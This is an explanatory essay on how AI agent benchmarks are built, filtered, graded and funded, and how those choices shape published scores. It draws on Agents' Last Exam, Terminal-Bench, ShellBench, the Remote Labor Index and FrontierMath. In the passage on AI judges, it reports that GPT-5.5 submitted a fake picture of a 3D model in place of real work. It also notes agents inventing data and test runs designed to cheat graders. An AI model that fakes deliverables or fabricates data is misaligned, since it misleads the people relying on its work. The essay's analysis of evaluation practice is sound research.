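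Designers can arrive at a 10 per cent success rate by making tasks hard enough to leave headroom, by filtering out tasks that models pass, or by choosing tasks to support a conclusion, so the rate alone doesn't show which method they used. The rule for admitting tasks is better evidence, especially if they wrote it before running any model. A rule based on hours of expert work suggests they wanted headroom, while one based on model results suggests filtering. Scores on the rejected tasks also help, because if the designers filtered by failure, models will have passed most of the tasks they rejected. A model that ranks much lower on this test than on similar ones may have been the one used for filtering. Choosing tasks to support a conclusion is the hardest method to prove because it depends on the designers' intentions. The signs are an unexplained selection, a rule that changed after the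 results came in, or a publisher who keeps quoting an old result after newer agents have beaten it.

A test built to make a point doesn't necessarily give slanted scores. In *JobBench*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) argue that tests of AI at work should focus on the duties people want to hand over, rather than those worth the most money. They chose occupations using a survey in which more than 1,500 workers rated their own duties. That choice fits their argument but has no obvious tendency to raise or lower agents' scores.

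### How Agents' Last Exam gathered its tasks

A team led by the University of California, Berkeley, first published Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional work, in June 2026. Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) built it because AI's success on benchmarks had outpaced its visible effect on the economy, a gap they attribute largely to the benchmarks. They chose 55 fields, from finance to robotics, by screening the occupations in O\*NET for work done on a computer and adding some newer kinds of work.

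More than 250 professionals submitted projects they had already finished, which had typically taken them days or weeks. Reviewers screened the proposals, engineers turned the accepted ones into runnable tests, and a committee of experts checked the reference answers, the grading tolerances and the instructions. The collection has 1,490 tasks. The team has published 150, keeps 1,017 private so that developers can't train on them, and is still checking the other 323.

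Each task had to match real professional practice, take an expert substantial time, and have an objectively checkable result. Applying a colour filter to a video was too small a task. Moving a running cheetah from one video into another was suitable because it involves tracking the animal, cutting it out, placing it in the new scene and matching the colours. The requirements are based on the work rather than on what models can do, which suggests that the test was made hard to leave room for models to improve.

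The grading is strict as well. In one task, the agent must transcribe a recording of an orchestra and submit a printable score, a music file and a screenshot of the notation software. Claude Opus 4.7 exported the music file, but the evaluators could not confirm the other two items. Under the task's rules, an agent scores zero if any item is missing, however accurate the notes are.

### Three tiers and a zero

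One run of a leading agent costs $3 to $10 per task on average, so Sun and colleagues sort the public tasks into three tiers to let other teams choose a set that fits their budget. The table shows the results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in the Codex harness, the combination with the highest overall success rate in the study.

| Tier | Tasks | How the team describes it | Success rate | Partial score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
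| Near-Term | 67 | Leading agents can partly complete these tasks | 38.1% | 64.7% |
| Full-Spectrum | 55 | At least one task from each field | 22.7% | 36.0% |
| Last-Exam | 38 | The hardest workflows, on which most agents pass nothing | 0.0% | 11.2% |
| All public tasks | 152 | Each task counted once | 24.0% | – |

The same agent passes 82 per cent of Terminal-Bench tasks. Its failure rate is 18, 62, 77 or 100 per cent, depending on the group of tasks.

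The tasks' use of graphical software explains little of the gap in pass rates with Terminal-Bench. On the 105 tasks that agents can attempt from a command line, GPT-5.5 passed 23.3 per cent, almost the same as on the full set. The five-hour time limit doesn't explain the zero pass rate in the hardest tier either, because only 6.4 per cent of runs there reached it. Sun and colleagues had one AI model summarise Claude Opus 4.7's failed attempts and another classify them. In that classification, 47 per cent of failures came from a poor strategy or giving up early, and 31 per cent from missing knowledge or invented data. Most of the rest were faults in carrying out the plan, including output in the wrong format (10 per cent). The results depend on the two models' accuracy, but they suggest that the tasks are mostly hard for the reasons their designers intended.

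The team, however, describes two of the tiers by how agents perform, and any group of workflows that most agents fail will have a low average score. If the same runs both defined the hardest tier and supplied its published scores, the finding that agents score about zero on it is close to circular. It isn't circular for a model released after the team fixed the tier, so a future score of 20 per cent there would be informative. A zero also wasn't inevitable for every agent, since four of the other set-ups built on mainstream harnesses each passed one of the 38 tasks.

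The hardest tier also raises the overall failure rate. GPT-5.5's average pass rate on the Near-Term and Full-Spectrum tiers alone is about 31 per cent, so adding the hardest tier raises its failure rate from about 69 to 76 per cent. All of the hardest tier is in the public set, while the private pool has a larger share of easier tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 passed a larger share of the full pool than of the public tasks.

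### "Three out of four real job tasks"

In July 2026 The College Fix, an American news site about universities, reported under the headline *‘Far from human level’* (2026) that AI models had scored below 25 per cent on the exam's job tasks. Five days later, PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 in Codex had completed 26.2 per cent of the assignments and 8.6 per cent of the hardest ones, and that Claude Opus 4.7 had failed all of the hardest.

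"Three out of four" is a fair rounding of 74 per cent. But PYMNTS introduced the figure by describing the full collection of 1,490 assignments, while the main results come from the public tasks, which are about a tenth of the total and harder than the rest. "Real job tasks" is accurate in that professionals had done this work, but it omits that the researchers asked for long, complex projects and rejected small ones, which fill much of most people's working day.

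The headlines were also out of date. On 15 July, Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026), the newsletter of the centre behind the exam, had reported that OpenAI's new GPT-5.6 Sol passed 30.6 per cent of the 152 public tasks, which put the best agent's failure rate at about 69 per cent. By the end of the year, the failure rate had fallen from three in four to roughly one in two, with Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0* page listing GPT-6.2 Astra at 47.5 per cent on version 1.1 of the exam and Claude Fable 5.2 at 46.9.

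Part of that improvement comes from a change in the tasks. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam* page reports success rates of 38.2 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 34.2 per cent for GPT-6 Astra on an earlier set of 147 public tasks. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* reports 43.4 and 42.6 per cent on the newer version's 122 tasks. For GPT-6 Astra, that is about 50 passes out of 147 and 52 out of 122. It passed more tasks on the smaller set, so besides removing tasks, the team must have repaired or replaced some, or someone must have run the agent again.

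In the paper's revised version, by contrast, GPT-5.5 in Codex scores lower: 24.0 per cent overall, down from the 26.2 per cent that PYMNTS quoted, and zero on the hardest tier, down from 8.6 per cent. The drop to zero could have come from a rerun, a corrected grader, or moving the few tasks it had passed into an easier tier. Only the last would mean that tasks were kept in the hardest tier because the agent failed them.

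The evidence is consistent with the researchers wanting a test that left agents room to improve, rather than setting out to show that agents fail. They did have a motive for making it demanding. Yiyou Sun, one of the core team, told an interviewer that many people were predicting agents would surpass humans in almost all jobs by 2027. "So, we created this exam to verify this claim," Sun said. The paper's introduction also takes a side on whether older benchmarks overstate AI's abilities. But the admission rules don't depend on agents failing, and the centre itself publicised the improvement to 30.6 per cent. The team's description of its tiers suggests some filtering, though no single model stands out as the likely filter.

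### What happens when designers drop the tasks a model passes

Filtering by failure can be far more severe than any admission rule in Agents' Last Exam. In an invented example, three models attempt 100 candidate tasks. Models A and B each pass 60, including 45 that both pass. Model C passes 70: 43 of the 45 that both A and B pass, 11 of the 15 that only A passes, 11 of the 15 that only B passes, and 5 of the 25 that both fail.

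| Tasks kept | Number | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All candidates | 100 | 60% | 60% | 70% |
| Those A fails | 40 | 0% | 37.5% | 40% |
| Those B fails | 40 | 37.5% | 0% | 40% |
| Those both fail | 25 | 0% | 0% | 20% |

Model A's failure rate rises from 40 to 100 per cent, although the model, the tasks and the grading are unchanged. Models A and B are equally good, but whichever one the designers used as the filter scores far worse than the other. Model C was not used as a filter, but its failure rate still doubles from 30 to 60 per cent because it shares many of the other models' weaknesses.

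A would probably score above zero on a second run, because some of its failures may have been bad luck. If it passed 8 of the 40 tasks it had failed, its score on the filtered benchmark would rise from zero to 20 per cent, which readers might mistake for an improvement in the agent.

Filtering also raises the share of broken tasks. If 5 of the 100 candidates are impossible, every model fails them, so all 5 remain after every filter. They make up 5 per cent of the original pool, 12.5 per cent of the tasks that A fails and 20 per cent of those that both A and B fail.

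Researchers in language processing ran into these problems years before there were agent benchmarks. HellaSwag, which Rowan Zellers and colleagues published in 2019, asks which of four endings best continues a short description. A program wrote the wrong endings, and the researchers kept the ones that fooled their models. People got more than 95 per cent of the questions right, while the best model got less than 48 per cent. In a 2021 study, *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Jason Phang and colleagues filtered test questions with each of 18 models. Filtering with stronger models lowered all the models' scores, but their ranking depended heavily on which model did the filtering. The filtering also favoured questions on which the human annotators had disagreed, so the comparison between models depended on the questions with the most doubtful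 answers.

*Humanity's First Exam*, which tests single answers rather than agents, publishes the filter used to choose its questions. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google DeepMind, wrote simple questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. It also needed "shock value", meaning that a leading model's failure would look absurd. This filter selected for embarrassing failures, but the top five of the 18 models later got 96 to 98 per cent of single answers right, because a question could qualify through one wrong answer from the weakest of the five filter models. The results can show that leading models sometimes fail at easy things, but not how often that happens in ordinary use.

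For version 4.0, Terminal-Bench removed a task as too easy only if every model in the latest generation solved it in all five attempts. Two of the 74 tasks met that condition. If an agent passed 34 per cent of the 74 tasks, including those two, removing them would lower its score by just under 2 percentage points.

### Bowman's argument against understatement

In *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2022), Samuel Bowman, a language researcher then at New York University, criticized academics who responded to commercial hype by playing down what AI systems could do. Some cited failures of old or weak models as if the best models shared them. Others treated scores on questions chosen to defeat a model as a measure of its general ability.

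Bowman argued that understating what AI systems can do damages researchers' credibility. People who have used a system and seen it work will discount what critics say, including warnings about real harms such as biased screening of job applicants. Understatement also leaves society less prepared for large changes if the technology keeps improving. Bowman and George Dahl had argued in 2021 that tests built to defeat current models guarantee low scores while obscuring the abilities researchers want to measure. Once designers remove the questions a model can answer, the test no longer shows whether the next model can still answer them.

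The July headlines fit the pattern. An office worker who read that agents fail three job tasks in four, and then saw one complete an afternoon's work in ten minutes, might reasonably stop trusting such reports. The headlines also described GPT-5.5 after its successor had come out. Overstatement does harm too, since a manager who believes an 82 per cent success rate applies to every kind of work may give an agent work it can't do. Bowman's argument is a stronger objection to careless reporting of hard tests than to building them.

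The main argument for hard tests is that a test everyone passes can't distinguish between agents. This is Terminal-Bench's stated reason for version 3.0, which has 74 tasks across seven fields. Six models tested on both versions had similar scores near the top of the scale on version 2.1.

| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Terminal-Bench 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.8% | 33.8% |
| Grok 4.5 | 79.3% | 17.8% |
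| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.9% | 21.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 78.4% | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.7% | 14.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74.6% | 14.6% |

Terminal-Bench 3.0 opened with a best score of about 34 per cent, from GPT-5.6 Sol, with Fable 5 close behind. The gap between the best and worst of the six models in the table grew from 9 points on the earlier version to 20. Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 rose from 4.9 to 12.7 points, which is large enough to matter to someone choosing between them. Fable 5's failure rate also rose, from 16 to 66 per cent, although the model was no worse. The harder version is better for comparing models, but neither failure rate shows how often Fable 5 fails at command-line work in general, because each depends on the difficulty the test's designers aimed for.

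Defenders also say that a hard test stays useful for longer, which is true, but not for very long. On HellaSwag, OpenAI's GPT-4 reached 95.3 per cent in 2023, four years after the best model had scored below 48. Agent tests now go out of date faster. The best score on Terminal-Bench 3.0 has risen from 34 to 42.7 per cent, and the leader on version 4.1 has 71.2. Some of the jump between versions comes from changes to the test, since version 4.0 gave agents up to eight hours per task and repaired 19 tasks. Anyone quoting a low score from a hard benchmark should first check its date and version number.

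### Checking that hard tasks are possible

A low score on a hard test is informative only if someone could have done better, and this needs checking. For version 2.1, Terminal-Bench (2026) repaired 28 tasks from an earlier release. Eight had given agents too little time, memory or other resources for at least one valid solution to finish reliably. In another, the instructions specified one dialect for a database query, but the grader was written for a different one. Several tasks that no agent had ever solved became solvable after the repairs, and no task remained unsolved.

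For version 3.0, the team checks each task in advance with three kinds of run. One carries out a known solution, another uses a leading agent, and a third deliberately tries to cheat. The known solution is the most useful check for a task that every agent fails, because it shows that the grader accepts at least one correct answer, though the grader might still reject others.

Agents' Last Exam relies mainly on the origin of its tasks to show that they can be done. A professional completed each project before submitting it, and the expert committee checks that the instructions contain enough information and that the tolerances aren't "impossibly narrow". This is good evidence that the work is possible, but weaker evidence that someone else could pass the test, because the original professional knew the client and the background and never had to satisfy the grading program. Giving the instructions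 to a second expert and grading the result with the same program would be a stronger check.

The JobBench team used the agents themselves to check whether its criteria could be met. The benchmark's 130 tasks, in areas such as journalism and technical sales, have 4,631 yes-or-no criteria, about 36 per task. The researchers ran a variety of agents on the tasks several times, and together the agents met 95.4 per cent of the criteria at least once. The best single set-up, Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, scored 45.9 per cent on the harder half of the benchmark, so most of the criteria that set-up missed were met by some agent on some attempt.

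The 95.4 per cent pools the successes of many agents over many runs, and no single agent came near it. It also doesn't show that any whole task can be completed. If one agent finds the right figures but writes a poor report, and another writes a good report with the wrong figures, every criterion counts as met even though neither agent has completed the task. Two criteria could even contradict each other and both pass this check.

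Li, Feng and colleagues also used the check as a filter. They kept a task only if the agents had together met more than 90 per cent of its criteria, which guaranteed a high total. This rule removes broken tasks, but also sound tasks that are beyond every current agent. Suppose agents average 50 per cent on seven candidate tasks and 10 per cent on three others that fail the check. Dropping the three raises the average from 38 to 50 per cent. The higher figure is better if those three tasks were broken, but it overstates what agents can do if the tasks were only very hard.

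### Slants that make agents look better

Companies announcing a product have the same choices and usually want a high number. The simplest way to get one is to quote an easier test. Claude Fable 5, for example, scores 83.8 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 33.8 per cent on version 3.0. A company can honestly quote the older version if the newer one isn't out yet, or to allow comparison with earlier models. Readers who see only the higher score will still overestimate the model.

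Another way is to quote a favourable part of a test. GPT-5.5's success rate on Agents' Last Exam is 38.1 per cent on the Near-Term tier but 24.0 per cent overall. Sun and colleagues recommend the Near-Term tasks for short-term competition on leaderboards because they give the most information for the money. Scores also vary by field. Averaged over harnesses, the partial scores of GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 were roughly 55 to 85 per cent in computational mathematics and in agriculture and the environment, but less than 25 per cent in education. An announcement about AI for farmers and one about AI for teachers could therefore report very different results from the same runs.

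Berkeley RDI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had a partial score of 53.6 out of 100 and a success rate of 30.6 per cent on the 152 public tasks. A reader who saw only the 53.6 could easily mistake it for the share of tasks completed.

Publishers can also leave out tasks that went badly or never ran. When OpenAI announced GPT-4.1 in April 2025, it reported 54.6 per cent on SWE-bench Verified after omitting 23 of the 500 problems because their solutions could not run on its systems. It said the score would be 52.1 per cent if those problems counted as failures. Two months earlier, Anthropic had reported 70.3 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, after omitting 11 problems for the same reason. For that figure, the model made several attempts at each problem and a scoring model picked the best. Without this help, it scored 63.7 per cent, or 62.3 per cent if the omitted problems count as failures. Its failure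 rate was therefore about 30 or 38 per cent, depending on the method. Both companies disclosed these choices, but in notes that most people who repeat a headline figure never read.

Terminal-Bench 4.0 dropped two tasks because models refused them. That makes sense in a test of skill, since a refusal may reflect a company's safety rules rather than a lack of skill. But to a customer who needs the work done, a refusal is a failure. If an agent passes 34 per cent of 74 tasks and refuses two others, dropping those two raises its score by about 1 percentage point. A publisher who also drops crashed attempts, tasks that ran out of time and tasks with disputed grading can add several points, with a sensible reason for each omission.

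## Who pays for the tests and who publishes them

People who publish test results usually have a sensible reason for leaving out refused tasks or quoting the easier of two versions of a test. But they have a conflict of interest if the result could benefit them or whoever pays them, for example because their employer sells one of the tested agents or the data that agents learn from. A conflict of interest doesn't make the result wrong, but it is a good reason to check the choices that could have affected the result.

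### Funding, authorship, tasks and access

A company can have at least four kinds of tie to a benchmark, and "funded by" describes only one of them.

Funding can be money, computing time or free use of a model. Koc and colleagues acknowledge that Amazon Web Services sponsored the computing for ShellBench, the benchmark of 100 everyday tasks. Amazon is also a large investor in Anthropic, whose models were among those tested. For Agents' Last Exam, Sun and colleagues thank the Tianqiao & Chrissy Chen Institute, a philanthropic body, and two companies, Snorkel AI and UniPat AI, for "financial and credit support". Snorkel sells data for training and testing AI models, and publishes the exam's results on its website. In their one-sentence statement, Sun and colleagues don't give amounts or say whether any backer can see the 1,017 private tasks.

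Authors choose the tasks, the grading and the wording of the abstract, so authorship can affect a result more than funding does. Six of ShellBench's 22 authors help maintain OpenClaw, one of the five harnesses in the comparison. Another eleven work for Parsewave, a company that builds tasks that AI developers use to train their models.

Parsewave also supplied the benchmark's tasks, using the same method by which it had already made training tasks for what Koc and colleagues call "leading AI labs". A model trained on such tasks might have an advantage on ShellBench because of the similar format. The researchers don't name the labs, so readers can't tell whether any of the 19 models had that advantage.

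A developer may see a test's questions or answers before its rivals do, or an evaluator may get access to a model that the public can't use. Meta, for example, gave the ShellBench team access to its Muse Wonder Full model through a non-public connection. An evaluator who wants the next model early has some reason to stay on good terms with the developer, even if neither pays the other.

### Which result would serve whom

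Several kinds of publisher can benefit from a low score, although people tend to look for inflated scores because the best-known publishers are companies announcing their own models.

| Publisher | Result that would serve it | Another result that could serve it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | A high score for its newest model | A low score on a test of dangerous abilities | OpenAI, GDPval |
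| Seller of agent products | A high score for its own product | A low score for models used without the product | Salesforce, CRMArena-Pro |
| Seller of training data | A low score on skills that more data could teach | A fast rise once developers have bought the data | Scale AI, Remote Labor Index |
| University with company partners | A striking score, high or low, that attracts attention | A score that pleases the partners it relies on | Berkeley, Agents' Last Exam |

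Publishers often report results that go against the incentives listed in the table. When OpenAI launched GDPval, its test of office work, the top model came from its rival Anthropic.

Salesforce sells software in which companies keep their customer records, along with AI agents that work in it. *CRMArena-Pro* (Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2025) tested how well agents handle sales and customer service in that software. All nine researchers worked at Salesforce. They filled the databases of two imaginary companies with about 29,000 and 55,000 invented records, and prepared 4,280 queries. About two-thirds of the professionals who tried the databases gave them one of the top two ratings for realism. The agents ran on models from OpenAI, Google and others, and searched the records with two of Salesforce's query languages.

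The leading agents succeeded about 58 per cent of the time when the request contained everything they needed, and about 35 per cent of the time when they had to get the information from a simulated customer by asking questions. The agents also almost never recognised confidential information. Instructing them to be careful helped, but often made them worse at their tasks.

Salesforce paid for the study, but that doesn't show which way the result is likely to lean. Salesforce sells agents, and a finding that they fail about two times in three could put customers off. But the test used general-purpose models with a few basic tools, so Salesforce could also present the failures as the problem that its own product solves, with its added instructions, safeguards and connections to a customer's data. The study's abstract also gives a more flattering figure that anyone promoting agents could have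 used instead, the best agents' success rate of over 83 per cent on workflow tasks.

Scale AI created the Remote Labor Index, the benchmark of freelance projects, with the Center for AI Safety. The company sells labelled data and human feedback to model developers, so it might sell data for every kind of project that agents fail. It says the benchmark is meant to find out whether AI can automate jobs, and that freelance work gives the clearest view of what agents can do on their own. Scale AI can have both this purpose and a commercial interest in the results. It also has other interests, since Meta, a model developer, bought 49 per cent of the company in June 2025.

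Human Resources Director's *Your AI agent isn't as capable as you think, research finds* reported on 17 June 2026 that the best agent on the index had scored only 4.17 per cent. "After six months we are still seeing less than 5%," said Udari Madhushani Sehwag, a research lead at Scale, who did not expect a rapid jump. By 12 July, The Decoder reported, Claude Fable 5 had the best score at 16.1 per cent, which lowered the best agent's failure rate from about 96 per cent to 84 per cent. Anthropic had already announced that model when the June article appeared, but the leaderboard did not yet include it.

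The Center for AI Safety titled its account of the July results *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The Center works on the risks of advanced AI, and fast progress makes its concerns look more urgent. The two publishers of the index have different interests. Scale's remark in June and the Center's title in July both fit the scores available at the time, though the rise partly came from a better harness and larger budgets.

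### How choices can favour a publisher

A stake in a test's result can affect the published score only through decisions about the test. ShellBench is a useful example because Koc and colleagues published enough detail to trace several of these decisions.

In the November 2026 version, OpenClaw had the highest average success rate of the five harnesses, at 45.2 per cent. In December the team added seven models, and OpenClaw came third. The table gives average success rates over the models that ran in all five harnesses. The December averages and those for the added models are calculated from the published scores.

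| Harness | November, 11 models | December, 18 models | The 7 added models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pi | 45.2% | 44.7% | 44.0% |
| Hermes | 45.1% | 43.0% | 39.7% |
| OpenClaw | 45.2% | 43.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude Code | 42.9% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Codex | 45.0% | 42.2% | 37.8% |

OpenClaw's lead over Pi in November was one hundredth of a percentage point, or about one extra pass in 9,900 attempts. In December it trailed Hermes by about eight passes in 16,200. Both gaps are too small to be meaningful. Pi's lead in December is larger, but it comes almost entirely from the added models. Claude Code was clearly last in November and second best with the additions. A team could therefore change the harness ranking by choosing which models to include. The figures give no sign that this team did so to help OpenClaw, and it published the less favourable ranking itself. The November abstract also described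 the effect of the harness as small.

The grading criteria also affect the ranking. When Koc and colleagues rescored the November attempts without the criteria on naming sources and avoiding outdated information, Codex rose from fourth place to first. In the dinner task, for example, eight of nine Codex attempts with GPT-6.1 Sol failed only because the note did not name its sources properly, compared with one of nine in OpenClaw. There are good arguments for requiring sources, but the requirement lowers Codex's score more than OpenClaw's.

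GPT-6.1 Sol also helped build and grade the test, in which it competed and came third. It helped sort the user requests behind the tasks and wrote short descriptions of typical scenarios from them. An automated review of each task's difficulty and fairness drew on trial attempts by GPT-6.1 Sol and one other model. GPT-6.1 Sol then graded 90 of the 100 tasks.

To check the grading by GPT-6.1 Sol, people judged a sample of criteria without seeing the model's verdicts. Its verdicts matched theirs on 250 of 278 criteria (89.9 per cent, with a kappa of 0.75). In a separate test, the model assessed 40 unchanged pieces of work repeatedly and gave six of them both a pass and a fail. For the human check, the team sampled by type of criterion and by verdict, so the overall agreement can't show whether the model graded OpenAI's models more leniently than others.

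The choice of judge would have made a far bigger difference on the Remote Labor Index. The Center for AI Safety tried replacing its human evaluators with AI judges that it had calibrated on older models. According to 凤凰网's *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site that summarises the Center's post, the AI judges scored GPT-5.5 nearly three times as high as the human evaluators did, and Claude Opus 4.8 about two and a half times as high. The human evaluators' scores were 6.3 and 8.3 per cent, so the AI judges' scores would have been nearly 19 and about 21 per cent. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted a fake picture of a 3D model, and an evaluator could detect the fake only by opening the model itself. The Center kept its human evaluators, but a developer that wanted a higher score or a cheaper test could have given plausible reasons for using the AI judges.

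### Private trials and missing results

A publisher can also get a good score by testing many times in private and releasing the best result. The most detailed evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. It ranks chatbots rather than agents, but developers can run private trials on agent tests too.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) examined the site's records and policies and found that a handful of companies could test several versions of a model privately and choose which score to make public. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4. Picking the best of 27 scores inflates the result just as picking the best of five harnesses does, but by more. If all 27 versions were equally good and their ratings varied by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest rating would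 on average be about 20 points too high. On the scale that such rankings use, a 20-point lead predicts that the model would win about 53 per cent of votes against a model that is in fact equally good.

In practice the versions will differ in quality, and trying several before releasing the best is normal product development. The bias comes from publishing the same score that was used to choose the winner. If the company collected new votes on the winning version and published only that result, most of the 20 points gained by luck would disappear.

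Companies with more models on the site also collected more data from it. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2 per cent of all the Arena's data and OpenAI 20.4 per cent. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) recounts that the site showed voters closed commercial models more often than open ones and removed fewer of the closed models. The data is valuable because it contains the kinds of questions voters ask. In an experiment, training on it raised a model's result on a related test by up to 112 per cent, equivalent to a rise from 20 to about 42 per cent. That test used questions like the Arena's, so the gain doesn't show that the model became better at anything else.

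This study also had a conflict of interest, because several of its authors worked at Cohere, a smaller developer whose models competed on the site. The Arena's operators disputed some of the calculations and defended private testing as a service open to all developers. The count of 27 private versions doesn't depend on the disputed calculations.

Missing results are hard to notice from outside. *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), an exclusive report on ShellBench's launch, puts the number of tested models at 13, including one from Nvidia. The November study covers 12 models and none from Nvidia, where two of its authors work. Koc and colleagues write that they plan to test smaller models later, including Nvidia's. The journalist may have made a mistake or seen an earlier draft, and readers cannot tell whether an Nvidia result exists.

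The Center for AI Safety was open about a gap in its Remote Labor Index results. 凤凰网 reports that US export controls interrupted the test of Claude Fable 5 after 218 of the 240 projects. The Center disclosed that the score would be 14.6 per cent if the agent failed all the remaining projects. The figures fit 35 successes, which is 16.1 per cent of 218 and 14.6 per cent of 240. The 15.8 per cent on the later leaderboard would fit 38 successes in all 240 projects. The interruption therefore explains why two slightly different scores for Fable 5 are in circulation.

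### OpenAI and FrontierMath

The best-known dispute about early access concerns FrontierMath, a set of several hundred very hard mathematics problems. It tests answers to single problems rather than agents at work. Epoch AI released it in November 2024 and said the problems were new and unpublished, so no model could have learned the answers. In December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25 per cent of them. Earlier models had solved about 2 per cent.

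Epoch AI disclosed only then that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known. In January 2025 Epoch AI explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI could see the problems and solutions, except for the solutions to a set of 50, which Epoch AI would withhold. The two had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train models on the material. Epoch AI admitted that it should have pressed for the right to tell contributors sooner.

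All four kinds of tie were present or possible here. OpenAI paid for problems that might not otherwise exist, but Epoch AI wrote and edited the benchmark. The main weakness was OpenAI's access to the problems, because outsiders reading its 25 per cent score had to trust its promise not to train on them. Even without training on the problems, a developer that has them can use them to choose between versions of a model, much as Meta could with its private versions on Chatbot Arena.

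When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch AI tested it and found that it solved about 10 per cent of the problems, a failure rate of 90 instead of 75 per cent. Epoch AI pointed out that OpenAI might have used a better harness or more computing power, and that the two tests covered different selections of problems. The released model also differed from the one in the December announcement. Each of these differences can lower a score, and nobody outside OpenAI could separate their effects, so the gap doesn't prove that OpenAI misused the problems.

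### Do results follow the sponsor?

There is little systematic evidence on this question. A convincing study would gather many benchmarks, record who paid for and wrote each one, and check whether a company's products rank higher in its own tests than in other people's. Apparently nobody has done this for AI agents on any scale.

The evidence from single cases is mixed. The Arena records show that some companies could select favourable scores, and on FrontierMath a developer's figure was well above an outside one. But Epoch AI found that developers' reported scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, match those from independent runs. GPQA Diamond has no harness to adjust and no environment to set up, so it leaves much less room for choice than agent tests do. OpenClaw came third of five harnesses both in ShellBench's December version and in Agents' Last Exam when every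 harness ran GPT-5.5. These results show no sign of a home advantage, but they cover only one product in two tests.

The effect of funding on results has been measured much better in medicine. In a 2017 review for Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical research, Andreas Lundh and colleagues combined 75 papers that had compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the treatment worked (95 per cent confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37). At that ratio, if half of the other studies reported that a treatment worked, about 64 per cent of sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion.

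By the usual measures, such as how researchers assigned patients to treatments, the sponsored studies were about as sound as the others, and they were better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who got which drug. The difference must therefore have causes other than carelessness. One may be the choice of comparison. In 2006, Stephan Heres and colleagues reviewed trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs with each other, and found that 90 per cent of the sponsored trials favoured the sponsor's drug. Since two rival drugs can't each be better than the other, the design of the trials must have affected some results, for example through the doses. People who compare agents make similar choices about the harness, the reasoning setting and the spending limit.

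The medical figures can't be used to correct AI scores. A drug company almost always wants its drug to work, whereas a data seller or a harness maker may benefit when agents fail. Drug companies may also sponsor trials mainly of drugs they already expect to succeed, which would account for some of the difference without any bias. The problem might be worse in AI because agent tests lack the registers and regulators that drug trials have, or milder because outsiders can repeat a public agent test in days. The medical figures do show that a sponsor effect of this size can exist in a field with strict methods, and that checking each study for technical errors would not reveal it.

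### What could reduce the problem

Disclosure is the easiest remedy. A useful disclosure would cover who paid, who chose the tasks, who saw the answers in advance and who could stop publication. Epoch AI's comparison of services that run AI models for customers comes close to this. Epoch AI wrote that it had kept full editorial control and that OpenRouter, one such service, had sponsored the computing costs. The article also lists faults that occurred on OpenRouter, such as a setting for the amount of reasoning that did not reach one provider, so readers who know about the sponsorship can see that the report did not flatter the sponsor.

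But disclosure doesn't change the figure, and those who repeat the figure often leave the disclosure out. Rubio-Licht names the OpenClaw Foundation as ShellBench's publisher and reports that four open-source harnesses, including OpenClaw, did slightly better than Claude Code, but doesn't mention that the foundation had an interest in that comparison. Mezha describes CRMArena-Pro as Salesforce's own benchmark without mentioning that Salesforce sells agents. 蕃新聞's *AI Agent表現不如預期 新研究揭不到5%任務能獨力完成* (2026), a Taiwanese report on the June figures, calls Scale AI a data-labelling company but doesn't explain why that might matter.

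Some publishers keep test tasks secret, or "held out", so that developers can't train on them. Agents' Last Exam keeps most of its tasks private, and the Remote Labor Index has published only 10 of its 240 projects. Secrecy is weaker when a model runs only on its developer's computers, because the evaluator has to send the tasks there. Epoch AI notes that the developer's own service may still be the best reference for how a model should perform, so evaluators with private tests face a trade-off between accurate scores and secrecy. Secret tasks also prevent outsiders from finding errors and give an advantage to whoever holds them. ShellBench's team has marked 20 of its 100 tasks for release. The other 80 remain with a group that includes maintainers of one of the harnesses, and outsiders can't check whether future versions of that harness benefit.

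Independent re-runs address more of the problem, because an outsider can change the harness, check whether a good result was luck by repeating it, and include models that the publisher left out. They are also fairly cheap compared with building a test. One full run on the public tasks of Agents' Last Exam cost about $570 for GPT-5.5 in Codex and $2,400 for Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code, while writing the tasks took more than 250 professionals.

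A re-run can go wrong too. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reports a difference of 23 percentage points on τ-bench between its own way of connecting to its model and the standard one. An outsider who used the standard connection might wrongly conclude that the company had exaggerated. A tester may also be only partly independent. Google's Kaggle team ran the ShellBench tasks chosen for release, which provided an outside check on the OpenClaw maintainers, but Google also makes Gemini 4 Carbon, one of the models in the test.

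Medical researchers publicly register a trial before it starts, so that others notice if the result never appears. An agent leaderboard could similarly log every model version that a developer submits. Singh and colleagues recommended limiting private versions and banning the withdrawal of scores. Neither rule can cover trials that a company runs on its own computers with public tasks, so a log would work best for tests with held-out tasks.

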